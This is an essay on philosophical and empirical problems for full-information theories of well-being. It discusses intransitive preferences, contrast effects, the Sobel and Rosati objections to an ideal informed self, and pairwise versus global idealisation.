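*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) reported that some people's preferences are circular. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes May's experiment, in which 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
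|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Seventeen students preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and nobody produced the opposite cycle. In each choice, the preferred partner was better on two of the three qualities. May therefore thought that the 17 were using the rule Muñoz discusses, on which the better option is the one that is better in most respects. Of the other 45 students, 21 ranked the partners from most to least intelligent. May concluded that in many economic situations no theory that gives each option a fixed place on a scale can describe people's preferences, even roughly. He also had theoretical arguments for this, but 17 students' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

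Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles on purpose, with real money. He used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize in dollars but showed the odds only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in odds between those two is too large to ignore.

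He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices in a first session fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. If we say that a student prefers whichever gamble he chose more often, six of the eight had preferences that formed a cycle. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

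The cycles depended heavily on the design of the gambles. In a new group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the gambles above, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in odds. He thought that ignoring small differences was generally a useful shortcut, and that it led people into cycles in his experiments because he had designed the gambles to exploit it.

Better information might remove such cycles. A self who knew the exact odds would see that every step from a to e raises the average payoff, and would have less reason to ignore the small differences.

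Information seems less likely to remove the cycles that Butler and Pogrebna (2018) studied in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*. They used the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, a fact about probability, to design simple lotteries over which they expected people's preferences to be circular. To illustrate the paradox, suppose there are three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. P pays $2, $4 or $9, Q pays $1, $6 or $8, and R pays $3, $5 or $7. P pays more than Q in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes, Q pays more than R in five of nine, and R pays more than P in five of nine. A person who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more therefore has circular preferences, even though she knows every prize and every probability.

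Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference over their lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on random variation. They also found that people's choices from larger and smaller sets were systematically inconsistent. For example, someone might choose one lottery from a set of three but reject it when choosing between it and one of the others. The pairwise and global definitions disagree for a similar reason: a third option can change someone's preference between the other two.

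### Changing preferences that look circular

People who face the same choice twice often answer differently. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that this variation can explain most of the reported cycles. They imagine a student, Jim, who meets his supervisor three times a week and offers her a choice of two places on campus each time. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, and chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often. She teaches in three different buildings and chooses whichever place is nearer to where she teaches that day, so her ranking from each building is transitive. The cycle appears only when Jim adds up her choices, just as Bykvist's three transitive rankings produced a cycle when combined.

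Tversky's method would have counted the supervisor as intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues ask instead whether a person who always has some transitive ranking, but not always the same one, could have made the observed choices. Let P(x, y) be the proportion of the time that someone chooses x over y. For any such person and any three options,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The supervisor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so they are just within the limit.

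Similar reasoning makes the choices of Tversky's most striking student look less strange. Any transitive ranking that puts e above a must also reverse at least one of the four steps between them. The student reversed these steps 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of the time. These add up to 75%, so someone whose rankings were always transitive could have chosen e over a in up to 15 of the 20 trials. The student did so in 17. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance could easily explain this student's departures from their model, and find a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight students.

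They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updating Tversky's prizes and adding two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation, both from the same student. In 107 data sets from other studies, including May's, they found four significant violations, which is no more than chance would produce.

Variation could explain May's result too, although this seems harder because all 17 cycles ran in the same direction. If each student's ranking changed between questions as freely as the supervisor's changes between days, three separate choices would form the common cycle with probability 8/27 and the opposite one with probability 1/27. Among 62 students, that gives about 18 cycles in one direction and two in the other, close to what May found. But the same calculation predicts that about nine students would rank the partners by intelligence, and 21 did.

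The dispute isn't settled. Regenwetter and colleagues report that a different statistical analysis (Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson, 2005) supported Tversky's conclusion, though it did not consider their model of changing preferences. They also accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data. *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018) cites Humphrey's finding that cycles persist when people face the same three choices again. But *Transitive Mate Preferences*, which returned to May's topic with repeated choices between potential partners, found that four transitive models all described the choices better than four models that allow cycles. True cycles are probably uncommon and seem to require carefully chosen options.

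On Regenwetter's account, a person has a transitive ranking at each moment, but the ranking can change with her state of mind. Ordinary day-to-day variation does not cause cycles in pairwise idealisation, because the definition starts every informed self from the person as she is now. But learning about a life can itself change her state of mind. The three informed selves, who each learn about a different pair of lives, could therefore have different rankings, and their verdicts could form a cycle even if each ranking is transitive.

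### How a rival option changes the view

Comparisons can depend on the set of options without forming a cycle. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a second, less attractive pen, hardly anyone chose it, but the share who took the elegant pen rose to 46%. Marketing researchers call an option like the second pen a *decoy*. Informed selves may be less swayed by decoys than these subjects were. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that decoys work mainly when numbers describe the options, and rarely when people can see what they are choosing.

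A rival can also determine whether people like or dislike an option's most important feature. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19 on average. Among people who saw only one, those shown the dictionary in good condition offered more, $24 against $20. Hsee's explanation is that few people know how many entries a music dictionary ought to have, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. If he is right, the comparison gave people information they lacked, and a self who was fully informed about even one of the dictionaries would not need the comparison.

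Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, argues that comparison can also take a person further from the truth. In Jian's example, Chad must choose between his marriage and a new relationship. He cherishes the marriage when he thinks about it on its own, but next to the new relationship it seems mundane, and the new relationship seems wonderfully quirky. He leaves his wife, and without the marriage to compare it with, the new relationship no longer seems quirky enough to appeal to him.

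Psychologists call this a *contrast effect*. Jian gives the example of a snobbish buyer who wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar seems expensive enough when he compares it with a very cheap Kia, but not when he considers it alone. A large body of research examines how one object can distort people's judgments of another. Jian argues that these findings apply to rival options, but does not report an experiment on choices like Chad's.

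A check for cycles would not reveal the problem. Suppose Chad can also leave both women, and his pairwise preferences put the new relationship first, the marriage second and being alone third. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it puts the new relationship first because of a distorted judgment. Jian suggests that Chad might do better to evaluate each option separately and then compare the results. In the earlier notation, I({x}) would score x without reference to any rival. Scores always produce a transitive ranking, but different selves would have to use the same scale, which the definition does not ensure.

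Jian considers two ways to defend comparison, one of which is to count only comparisons free from distorted judgments. Jian objects that a rational choice should make sense from the person's actual point of view, which may include the distortion. This objection has little force against full-information accounts, because they are theories of what is good for a person and already exclude her mistaken beliefs. But these accounts still need a way to tell which of Chad's two views of the new relationship is mistaken.

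The other defence accepts the choice as rational. Chad can go on preferring the new relationship whenever he remembers his marriage, so perhaps he has nothing to regret. Jian replies that a forward-looking person should not have to keep recalling a lost option to value what he has. The defence also looks weak as an account of Chad's good, because it implies that he is better off in a relationship he does not value while living in it, and Bykvist's cases have shown how hard that is to accept.

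### Errors that cancel

Evaluating options separately can also introduce errors. *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, a post on LessWrong, describes two people, Alice and Bob, choosing between two projects that reduce carbon emissions. Alice estimates how much project X would reduce emissions and multiplies this by her estimate of the value of each tonne. Bob does the same for project Y. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they correctly estimate reductions of 110 tonnes for X and 100 for Y. If Alice values a tonne at 8 units and Bob values it at 10, she will score X at 880, he will score Y at 1,000, and they will choose the worse project. They could have avoided this error by comparing the two reductions directly, which doesn't require estimating the value of a tonne.

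The same thing can happen when errors are added instead of multiplied. Let v(x) and v(y) be the true values of two options. Suppose that one person's estimates of both contain a shared error s, and that each also contains an error of its own, e(x) or e(y). The difference between her estimates is

[v(x) + s + e(x)] − [v(y) + s + e(y)] = v(x) − v(y) + e(x) − e(y).

When a person compares two options, an error common to both cancels out. For example, a woman who overestimates how easily she makes friends may overrate life in Lisbon and life in Oslo by about the same amount and still choose correctly between them.

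One objection is that Alice and Bob could have compared notes. According to the post, that would work in their case, but real estimates rarely share a step as obvious as the value of a tonne. Another objection is that a single person would not disagree with herself. A commenter answers this with an experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), who asked some people the same trivia questions again three weeks later. Averaging a person's two answers gave about a third of the improvement that came from asking a second person. People's errors therefore vary between occasions, so even two versions of the same woman might not make the same mistake about Lisbon and Oslo.

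In pairwise idealisation, one self judges both options in a pair, so errors that affect both equally cancel. This is an advantage over scoring each option separately, and global idealisation has it for every pair at once. But contrast effects do not cancel, because they push the two options in opposite directions. Whether direct comparison helps depends on which kind of error is larger, and that probably differs from case to case. A sensible procedure might use both direct comparison and separate scores, and look more closely wherever they disagree.

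### What people do when they see the conflict

If a cycle is a mistake, people who notice one in their own preferences should want to correct it. Most of Tversky's subjects told him that people are and should be transitive. One student, shown the cycles in his own choices, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the shortcut that produces such cycles, the student called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably used it in real decisions. Tversky also cites a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon as evidence that people tend to change their choices to remove a cycle once they see it.

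In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Tversky obtained a different result for another principle of rational choice, *independence*, which many theorists regard as a requirement of reason. It holds roughly that a choice between two gambles should not depend on outcomes that both gambles share. Students made choices that tested the principle, read arguments for and against it, and could then choose again. Most of those who had violated it kept their original choices even after considering the arguments.

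In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included transitivity and independence, and the subjects had money at stake. They then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had selected, the experimenters showed her the conflict and let her change her choices, drop the rule or leave both alone. Most people had wanted to follow the standard rules, and they revised their choices to fit a rule more often than they gave up the rule. These revisions are better evidence of a mistake than a violation alone, because the subjects were correcting themselves by a standard they had accepted.

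The two experiments' results may differ because of what people saw first. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw each rule before making the choices that tested it, and an abstract rule can look obvious until it conflicts with something a person wants. Slovic and Tversky's subjects had already made their choices and read a defence of them. An extrapolation that includes a period of reflection would have to specify this order too, since it might affect the result. It would also have to specify how to repair a cycle, because reversing any one of three circular preferences makes them transitive, and each reversal gives a different ranking.

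Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question the idea of correcting preferences in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and expect to find coherent preferences once the errors are removed. Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence that such preferences exist. They imagine a customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on how a cafeteria displays them, and compare this customer with a "SuperReasoner" who has the same feelings but perfect information, attention and self-control. The display might still affect what the SuperReasoner wants, because finding cake more tempting at the front of the counter is not an error in reasoning.

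Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner agent. A full-information account can be defended similarly. It defines a person's good by what she would prefer after learning certain facts, and this can be true of her even if she has no such preference now. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did not need a hidden ranking to decide that they wanted to change a choice when they saw a conflict. But this defence does not guarantee coherence. If the SuperReasoner still wants cake under one display and fruit under another, her informed preference depends on the display, and further facts about cake and fruit will not settle which is better for her.

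## Whether one mind could be informed about every option

The global definition relies on a self who knows every life open to a person and ranks them all from one standpoint. In the mid-1990s, two philosophers argued that no such self is possible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach "unworkable", and Rosati attacked it on similar grounds a year later. Their arguments share a core:

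1. To rank a person's possible lives properly, the informed self must know what each would be like for her to live.
2. For some lives, nobody can know this without living them.
3. Living some lives leaves a person unable to experience certain others as she would otherwise have experienced them.
4. So if a person's options include lives of these kinds, no single self can know them all in the way that ranking requires.

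For example, a woman who has spent twenty years as a surgeon in war zones cannot then learn what a sheltered life is like. She could move to a quiet village, but she would experience it as a refuge from war. The conclusion does not follow if there is a way around the third premise, such as making her forget the war. Sobel therefore considers several ways of informing her.

### Learning about a life from a report

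The simplest method is to give her a complete description of each life. Reading about a life changes a person much less than living it, so she could read about all of them and keep her own outlook. Sobel objects that some experiences carry information that a person can get only by having them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has since made this idea well known in her work on transformative experiences, such as having a first child. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* attributes to her the "Knowledge Premise" that you can know what it is like to do something only if you have done it. Paul concludes that people cannot rationally make such choices by estimating how much they would value each outcome, because they have no basis for the estimate.

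The premise is too strong as a general rule. Someone who has crossed the Atlantic by ship knows roughly what it would be like to cross the Pacific. People can also rank experiences they have never had. Someone who has never broken a bone knows that one broken finger is better than two broken legs. But these are easy cases, and a description may not be enough for a woman comparing life as a nun with life as a mother of five.

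In a 2006 doctoral thesis on desire-satisfaction theories, Anton Tupa rejects the first premise instead. He doubts that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense", and thinks that a judge could assess a life correctly without taking up the point of view of the person living it. If the woman read in a report that motherhood would exhaust her for a decade, attach her deeply to her children and leave her glad that she had them, she might know enough to choose without knowing how the attachment feels.

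If the report could state how good each life would be for her, she could copy out the ranking. A full-information account cannot allow this, because on such an account her preference is what makes one life better for her than another. The report can give her only neutral facts, such as how strong her feelings would be and what she would think of her life in old age, and she has to form her own preference in response. A self who had also lived the life might respond differently, and Tupa needs a reason to prefer the response of the self who has only read about it.

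### Living the lives in sequence

In what Sobel calls the serial version, the informed self lives each life in turn and remembers the earlier ones. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) uses the assassination of John F. Kennedy to show how these memories cause a problem. If every life open to a person includes 1963, the news will shock her only in the first life in which she hears it. She will remember it in later lives, so she will not learn what hearing it would be like for the person who actually led them. The same is true of every surprise and every first experience.

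Her memories may also change what she does. If she remembers a disastrous marriage and the same man proposes again, she will probably either refuse him, which would make it a different life, or accept him with a dread that the actual person would not feel.

The order in which someone tries options can affect how she rates them, even with ice cream. Campbell remarks that a flavour may get a lower rating after Mint Chocolate Chip than after Lima Bean Delight. Sobel's tasting test, described earlier, addressed this by cleansing the taster's palate and varying the order. Varying the order does not solve the problem for someone comparing lives, because she would lead every life after the first with memories of earlier ones. She would need to have those memories erased between lives.

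### Living them with amnesia

In the amnesia version, the informed self lives the first life without knowing that she has led or will lead any other. She then forgets it completely, lives the second in the same way, and continues until she has lived them all. At the end she recovers all her memories and compares the lives. Campbell likens this to a series of dreams that each seem real while they last, and that the dreamer recalls vividly on waking. He adds that the informed self's memory must be good enough to preserve how each moment felt at the time, whatever she came to think of it later.

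This deals with Kennedy's assassination, which would shock her in every life. But it is unclear what standard she would use to judge the lives once her memories return. Sobel argues that the limits which full information removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, people may treasure a friendship partly because they have time for only a few, and a career partly because they gave up others for it. A self who remembers a thousand careers might not see why anyone would care so much about one. Sobel also argues that her views would differ at different stages of the process, which raises the question of whether a person has a single informed self.

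Campbell thinks the amnesia version can work, but he gives the informed self an easier task. She rates each life only for satisfaction, or how good it feels from the inside. He assumes there is a fact about how satisfying each life is, so judges with different outlooks should largely agree. He does not ask which life she prefers, because she may not prefer the most satisfying one. The most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and most people would not want that life for themselves even if they knew how satisfying it was.

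This is a good defence of using the informed self to measure satisfaction. It does not help a full-information account, which cannot assume that a fact already exists for her to detect.

### Madness and contempt

Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the informed self mad. A thousand lives of 80 years each would leave her with 80,000 years of memories, including every disaster and cruelty the person might have lived through or committed. A theorist can reply that the informed self is ideal by stipulation and can therefore absorb what would break a human mind. This keeps her sane, but she is useful only because she resembles the person whose good is in question, and making her tougher makes it harder to tell what she would want.

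Even if the informed self stays sane, she may think badly of her actual self. Sobel worries that, having known such an exalted state, she might conclude that someone as limited as the actual person would be better off dead. People sometimes say the same about the prospect of severe brain damage, though many who live with serious impairments disagree. The informed self could make a similar mistake by judging the person's life by how far it falls short of her own rather than by how good it is.

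If an early death is not among the options, the advisor's contempt may do no harm, since she could think every life on the list worse than death and still rank them correctly. The objection matters when death is an option, because she would rank it first. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* thinks it would be more sensible for her to want to raise the person to her own level, though this is possible only if the person's options include it. A theorist could instead require her to disregard the contrast with her own condition. That seems reasonable, but it means deciding in advance that one of her reactions is an error, and the theory was meant to rely on her reactions.

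### Whether the judge has a point of view

Rosati doubts that the informed self is possible because of the personality such a self would need. Norlin (1995) sets out the argument in a review of Rosati's paper. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and one of "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate either life fully, a person must already have a certain character. To appreciate both, an informed self would have to change character so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer either.

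Shemmer summarises the argument slightly differently. To compare two ways of experiencing an event, the informed self would have to occupy both points of view at once, which is impossible if they conflict. He thinks the argument succeeds against Railton's account as it stands.

The weak step is "at once". Campbell's dreamer compares her lives after waking, from memory. Similarly, a woman who has lost her faith can remember what prayer was like and compare her old life with her new one. But she only remembers the pull of prayer, while she still feels the pull of her secular life. Memory can preserve how strong a feeling was, which is all Campbell's ratings need. It is less clear that memory can give the two outlooks equal influence over what she now prefers. If it cannot, she will judge both lives from the outlook she has when she compares them.

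Norlin is right that Rosati has not proved the informed self impossible. Rosati shows that trying to imagine such a person leads to serious difficulties, but people may be unable to imagine many things that are possible. Still, a theorist who defines a person's good by the informed self's preferences needs to say what personality that self has, because the preferences depend on it.

### Whether her advice has authority

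Rosati argues that even if the informed self is possible, its wishes may have no authority over the actual person. She assumes a form of *internalism*, the view that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. For advice, this means that the person must care at least a little when she learns that her informed self wants something for her. Norlin describes a woman who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her informed self needs empathy that the actual woman lacks. Without that empathy, she may be no more moved by the advice than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

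According to Shemmer, Rosati thinks that a person could reasonably say that the fully informed self is "not really her". Informing her would require so many changes that nobody can be sure they would not also give her repugnant traits. But Rosati does not require the two to be the same person in the ordinary sense. Rosati would accept the advice as authoritative if it addressed the concerns that made the person want a better-informed view.

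Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers two of Rosati's arguments. One is that full-information accounts cannot help a person decide what kind of person to be, because they identify her with her present motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are among her motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, for example, she already has some reason to listen to an empathetic advisor. This seems right, though it does not help a woman who has no such wish.

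The other argument is that becoming fully informed would change a person's motives too much for her judgments to keep their authority. Beaulieu replies that the changes would be beneficial. This risks the same circularity as stipulating that the advisor is benevolent, since "beneficial" means good for the person. Beaulieu could avoid this by arguing that the changes improve the person's accuracy or understanding, but greater understanding can come with changes in taste or temperament that are not improvements.

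A different strategy is to reject internalism. Sarch (2010) examines Rosati's five arguments for it and finds that none succeeds. Campbell gives a supporting example: an addict whom others force to quit may be better off, perhaps because he regains his dignity or autonomy, even if he will never be able to appreciate it. If this is correct, the informed self's wishes could determine what is good for a person who does not care about those wishes. But many people find preference-based theories attractive because they tie a person's good to what she cares about. A defender who gives up that tie has less reason to consult the person's preferences, informed or not.

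### Whether a perfect deliberator could deliberate

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, raises a problem that would remain if all of Sobel's and Rosati's objections failed. His argument concerns knowledge of what one will do:

1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about at least one possible action.
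3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.
4. So no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational.

Baker revises the first premise to meet objections. People often know what they will do because they have just decided to do it, and this knowledge depends on deliberation rather than preventing it. He therefore limits the premise to knowledge from other sources, such as brain scans or an infallible oracle. An omniscient agent would have that knowledge too.

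Ordinary predictions also leave room for doubt. A writer who knows she never finishes a paper without a deadline can still sensibly consider doing so, since this time might be different. Baker replies that an omniscient agent would have no doubts. In an invented example, an agent who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent truths is only about 37% sure that all of them are true, so she does not know that they are.

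Another objection, from David Hunt, is that knowing you will do something does not mean you have to do it. Baker argues that plausible rules about which beliefs and intentions fit together would still force an omniscient agent to reason as if her actions were inevitable.

His target is any theory on which a person's reasons for action are all explained by what an omniscient, perfectly rational version of her would do or advise. He leaves open whether the argument also applies to theories of a person's own good, such as Railton's. The argument probably does not apply to the global definition. I(S) has to know all about the options, but a theorist can exclude knowledge of which one she will recommend, because that fact is about her. People can also have preferences about a future they are certain of. A patient who knows that she will have an operation tomorrow can still wish that she did not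 need it. The argument is a greater threat to accounts that rely on a decision, such as Rawls's.

### Asking for less information

Most of these objections assume that the informed self knows everything about the lives she compares. Norlin points out that "full information" could instead mean everything a person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes *ideal* preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from *informed* preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgment about her options. He accepts that critics have cast doubt on theories based on ideal preferences, but defends those based on informed ones. On his account, the amount of information required can vary with the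 person and the choice, and her preferences can still count towards her welfare if they are partly inconsistent.

Fumagalli answers an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that a self with a radically different brain cannot judge a person's welfare because it is a different individual. The objection has much less force against informed preferences, because a person can acquire accurate information about her options and remain recognisably herself. Fumagalli also denies that his theory needs the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues criticise. The theory sets conditions on preferences without specifying the psychological process that produces them.

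As an example, he cites a method devised by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under their method, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with some feature that has no bearing on her welfare, the method does not rank the options unless she has demonstrably misunderstood them. So it would not rank cake and fruit for the cafeteria customer whose choice depends on the display. The method suits small, repeated choices, but most people choose a career or a spouse too few times to show whether their choices would vary.

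Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson propose instead that informed preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person. An informed self could then be useful without being perfect. Fumagalli fairly replies that it is hard to tell when preferences are good evidence of welfare without a theory of what welfare is. But his own main argument is that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences *tends* to benefit people more than satisfying other preferences. We would expect such a tendency if these preferences were good evidence of welfare, but if welfare consisted in satisfying them, there should be no exceptions.

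A theorist who adopts a moderate standard of information must also say how much information is enough. A woman who has read a careful guide to nursing might prefer it to translating, then change her mind after a month on a ward. If she counts as informed both times, she has two conflicting informed preferences. If she counts as informed only after the month on the ward, the theorist must explain why she needs a month's experience but not a year's.

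Fumagalli's proposal and pairwise idealisation relax different demands. Fumagalli's proposal requires a person to have accurate information about all her available options, but she does not have to know what it would be like to experience any of them. Pairwise idealisation requires her to know about only two options, but she must know everything relevant about both. A theory could relax both demands by requiring accurate but limited information about two options at a time.

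### What remains when the self knows only two lives

Informing a self about two lives greatly reduces some of these problems and leaves others almost unchanged. The table assumes lives of 80 years.

| Problem | Self informed about 1,000 lives | Self informed about two lives |
|---|---|---|
| Some lives can be known only by living them | She may have to live all 1,000. | She may have to live both. |
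| Earlier lives affect later ones | She comes fresh to one life and not to the other 999. | She comes fresh to one life and not to the other. |
| Madness | She has 80,000 years of memories. | She has 160 years of memories, though one terrible life could be enough. |
| Contempt for the actual person | Her experience far exceeds any human being's. | The gap is much smaller. |
| No settled personality | She must appreciate every outlook in the set. | The problem remains if the two lives need opposed outlooks. |
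| Lack of authority | She may have changed beyond recognition. | She has usually changed less, but one new trait can be enough. |

Order effects are easier to detect with two lives than with many. One informed self could live x and then y, and another could live y and then x. If they agree on which life is better, the order probably did not determine their preference. Ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The check does not help when the two selves disagree, and when they agree, both could still share a bias.

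Rosati's problem about personality is the hardest to escape, because her case involves only two lives. Someone who must appreciate both sympathy and obtuseness faces the same difficulty whether or not she also knows 998 other lives. Bykvist found a similar difficulty in a choice between marrying and staying single, where the person's standard of judgment changes with the life she leads. The authority problem can also arise with few options, because the tactless woman could acquire empathy while learning about a single life, and that would make her a different sort of judge.

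A large advantage of pairwise idealisation is that its failures are local. Suppose a woman could become a nurse, a translator or a nun in a closed order, and nobody could fully appreciate life both as a nurse and as a nun. No self could then be informed about both of those lives, so the pairwise definition cannot rank them. It can still compare translating with either. A self informed about all three lives is also impossible, so the global definition cannot make any of the three comparisons. With 1,000 lives, one incompatible pair would rule out one of the 499,500 comparisons under the pairwise definition and all of them under the global definition.

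The missing comparison can also make the woman's ranking violate transitivity. If nursing is better for her than translating, and translating is better than life as a nun, transitivity implies that nursing is better than life as a nun. But under the pairwise definition it is not, because no possible informed self prefers nursing to life as a nun. A theorist could add a rule that fills such gaps by transitivity, provided that the other comparisons do not form a cycle.

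A person might also be able to absorb any two of three outlooks but not all three. Every pairwise self is then possible, so no pairwise verdict is missing. But the earlier proof that pairwise verdicts are transitive relies on a self informed about all three lives, which cannot exist in this case. The proof therefore does not rule out a cycle, and if the verdicts do form one, there is no better-informed self whose ranking could resolve it.

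## Whether full information picks out a single ideal self

The global definition ranks what is good for a person as she would rank it if she knew everything about every life open to her. Even if someone could know all this and still have a settled point of view, the definition works only if exactly one self fits that description, or if all those who fit it agree. Sobel doubted both. His objection, known as the problem of "too many voices", is that several selves may each have a good claim to be the fully informed version of one person, and they may want different things for her.

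### How one person could have several informed selves

At 25, the woman choosing between nursing, translating and farming is restless and admires self-sacrifice, but by 50 she is more patient and would like time to read. Even if she knew everything about the three careers at both ages, she might favour nursing at 25 and translating at 50. Saying that nursing is better for her at 25 and translating at 50 doesn't settle which she should choose, because she has to choose a career at 25 that she may still be in at 50. Bykvist sets this problem aside by assuming that a person keeps each attitude, at the same strength, throughout any given life, which simplifies his cases but is true of few real lives.

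Even with a fixed starting date, the order in which she learns things can matter. In an invented example, her liking for solitude starts at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Learning about farming raises it and learning about nursing lowers it, but each has less effect when her view is already settled. If her liking is at L, the change is 0.6 × (1 − |L|). If she learns about farming first, her liking rises to 0.6, and nursing then lowers it by only 0.24, to 0.36. If she learns about nursing first, she ends at −0.36, so the same information leaves her disliking solitude instead of liking it.

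Someone who updates her beliefs by the standard rules of probability reaches the same conclusion whichever of two pieces of evidence she receives first, so if the order changes her conclusion, she has made a mistake. We have no comparable rule for how wants should respond to experience. If having the same experiences in a different order would produce two selves with different wants, a theorist therefore cannot dismiss either self as irrational.

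How she receives the information may also matter. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy relies on repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can affect people's desires differently depending on how people represent them. For example, a film about night shifts on a cancer ward might put the woman off nursing even if a written report of the same shifts would not. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't solve the problem. A close-up of one dying patient is more vivid than a table showing that 900 out of 1,000 patients recovered, but the table is a better guide to what the work achieves.

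Most accounts also improve more than the person's information, so they have to choose which traits to improve. Suppose the woman's father is ill, and she could work as a nurse near him or as a translator abroad. She might stay if she were more compassionate, but go if she were more detached. Yudkowsky's proposal makes people more like the people they wish they were, but she may wish to be both more compassionate and less easily swayed by other people's needs. A theorist who decides for her that compassion is the real improvement relies on a view about what is good, which the theory was supposed to provide.

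If each of these four choices had only two reasonable settings, there would already be 16 informed selves. They might still agree about most things, so the next question is whether having the same information would lead them to agree.

### Why learning more need not bring agreement

Loeb (1995) traces the trouble to the two powerful intuitions that make full-information theories appealing, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and argues that no single theory can accommodate both. Roughly, it seems that a person's good should be able to motivate her, and also that she can be wrong about it and learn more. These demands become harder to satisfy together as information increases. A self who has learned only a little may still be wrong, but one who has learned everything may want things that do not motivate the actual person. Many compromises are possible, and each gives a different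 informed self. Loeb concludes that we should reject these theories, even though they have survived many clever counterexamples.

The selves might not converge even if they also learned about each other. As Bykvist's example of the bachelor showed, learning this removes only the wants that a person holds on condition that she will keep them.

Ideals are not conditional in this way, so two informed selves can keep different ones. Suppose one self holds that marriage is sacred and another holds that nobody should depend on a spouse. Each knows every fact about married and single life, and knows that she would have held the other's ideal if she had learned the same facts in a different order. The first concludes that she could have lost her faith, and the second that she could have been taken in. Neither has to give up her ideal, and they have no further facts to learn.

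Stipulating that ideal selves care only about what is objectively desirable would force them to agree, but it creates a further problem for theories that use preferences to break ties. Bykvist points out that if nursing and translating are equally desirable, such a self will be indifferent between them. Her preferences then cannot settle which is better for this woman.

### Which procedure counts as ideal

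The disagreement would matter less if one procedure for producing informed selves were clearly right. A well-developed argument for doubting this starts from the claim that something is valuable for a person if and only if, *and because*, she would favour it after idealisation. The word "because" means that her informed self's favouring the thing makes it valuable, rather than merely detecting a value it already had.

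If a machine's goal of making paperclips is written into its code, its designers can give it any amount of knowledge while keeping that goal fixed. They don't need to idealise the machine to find out what it values, because they can read the code. People have no such code, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that idealisation is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. So we cannot require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because what counts as her values depends on the result.

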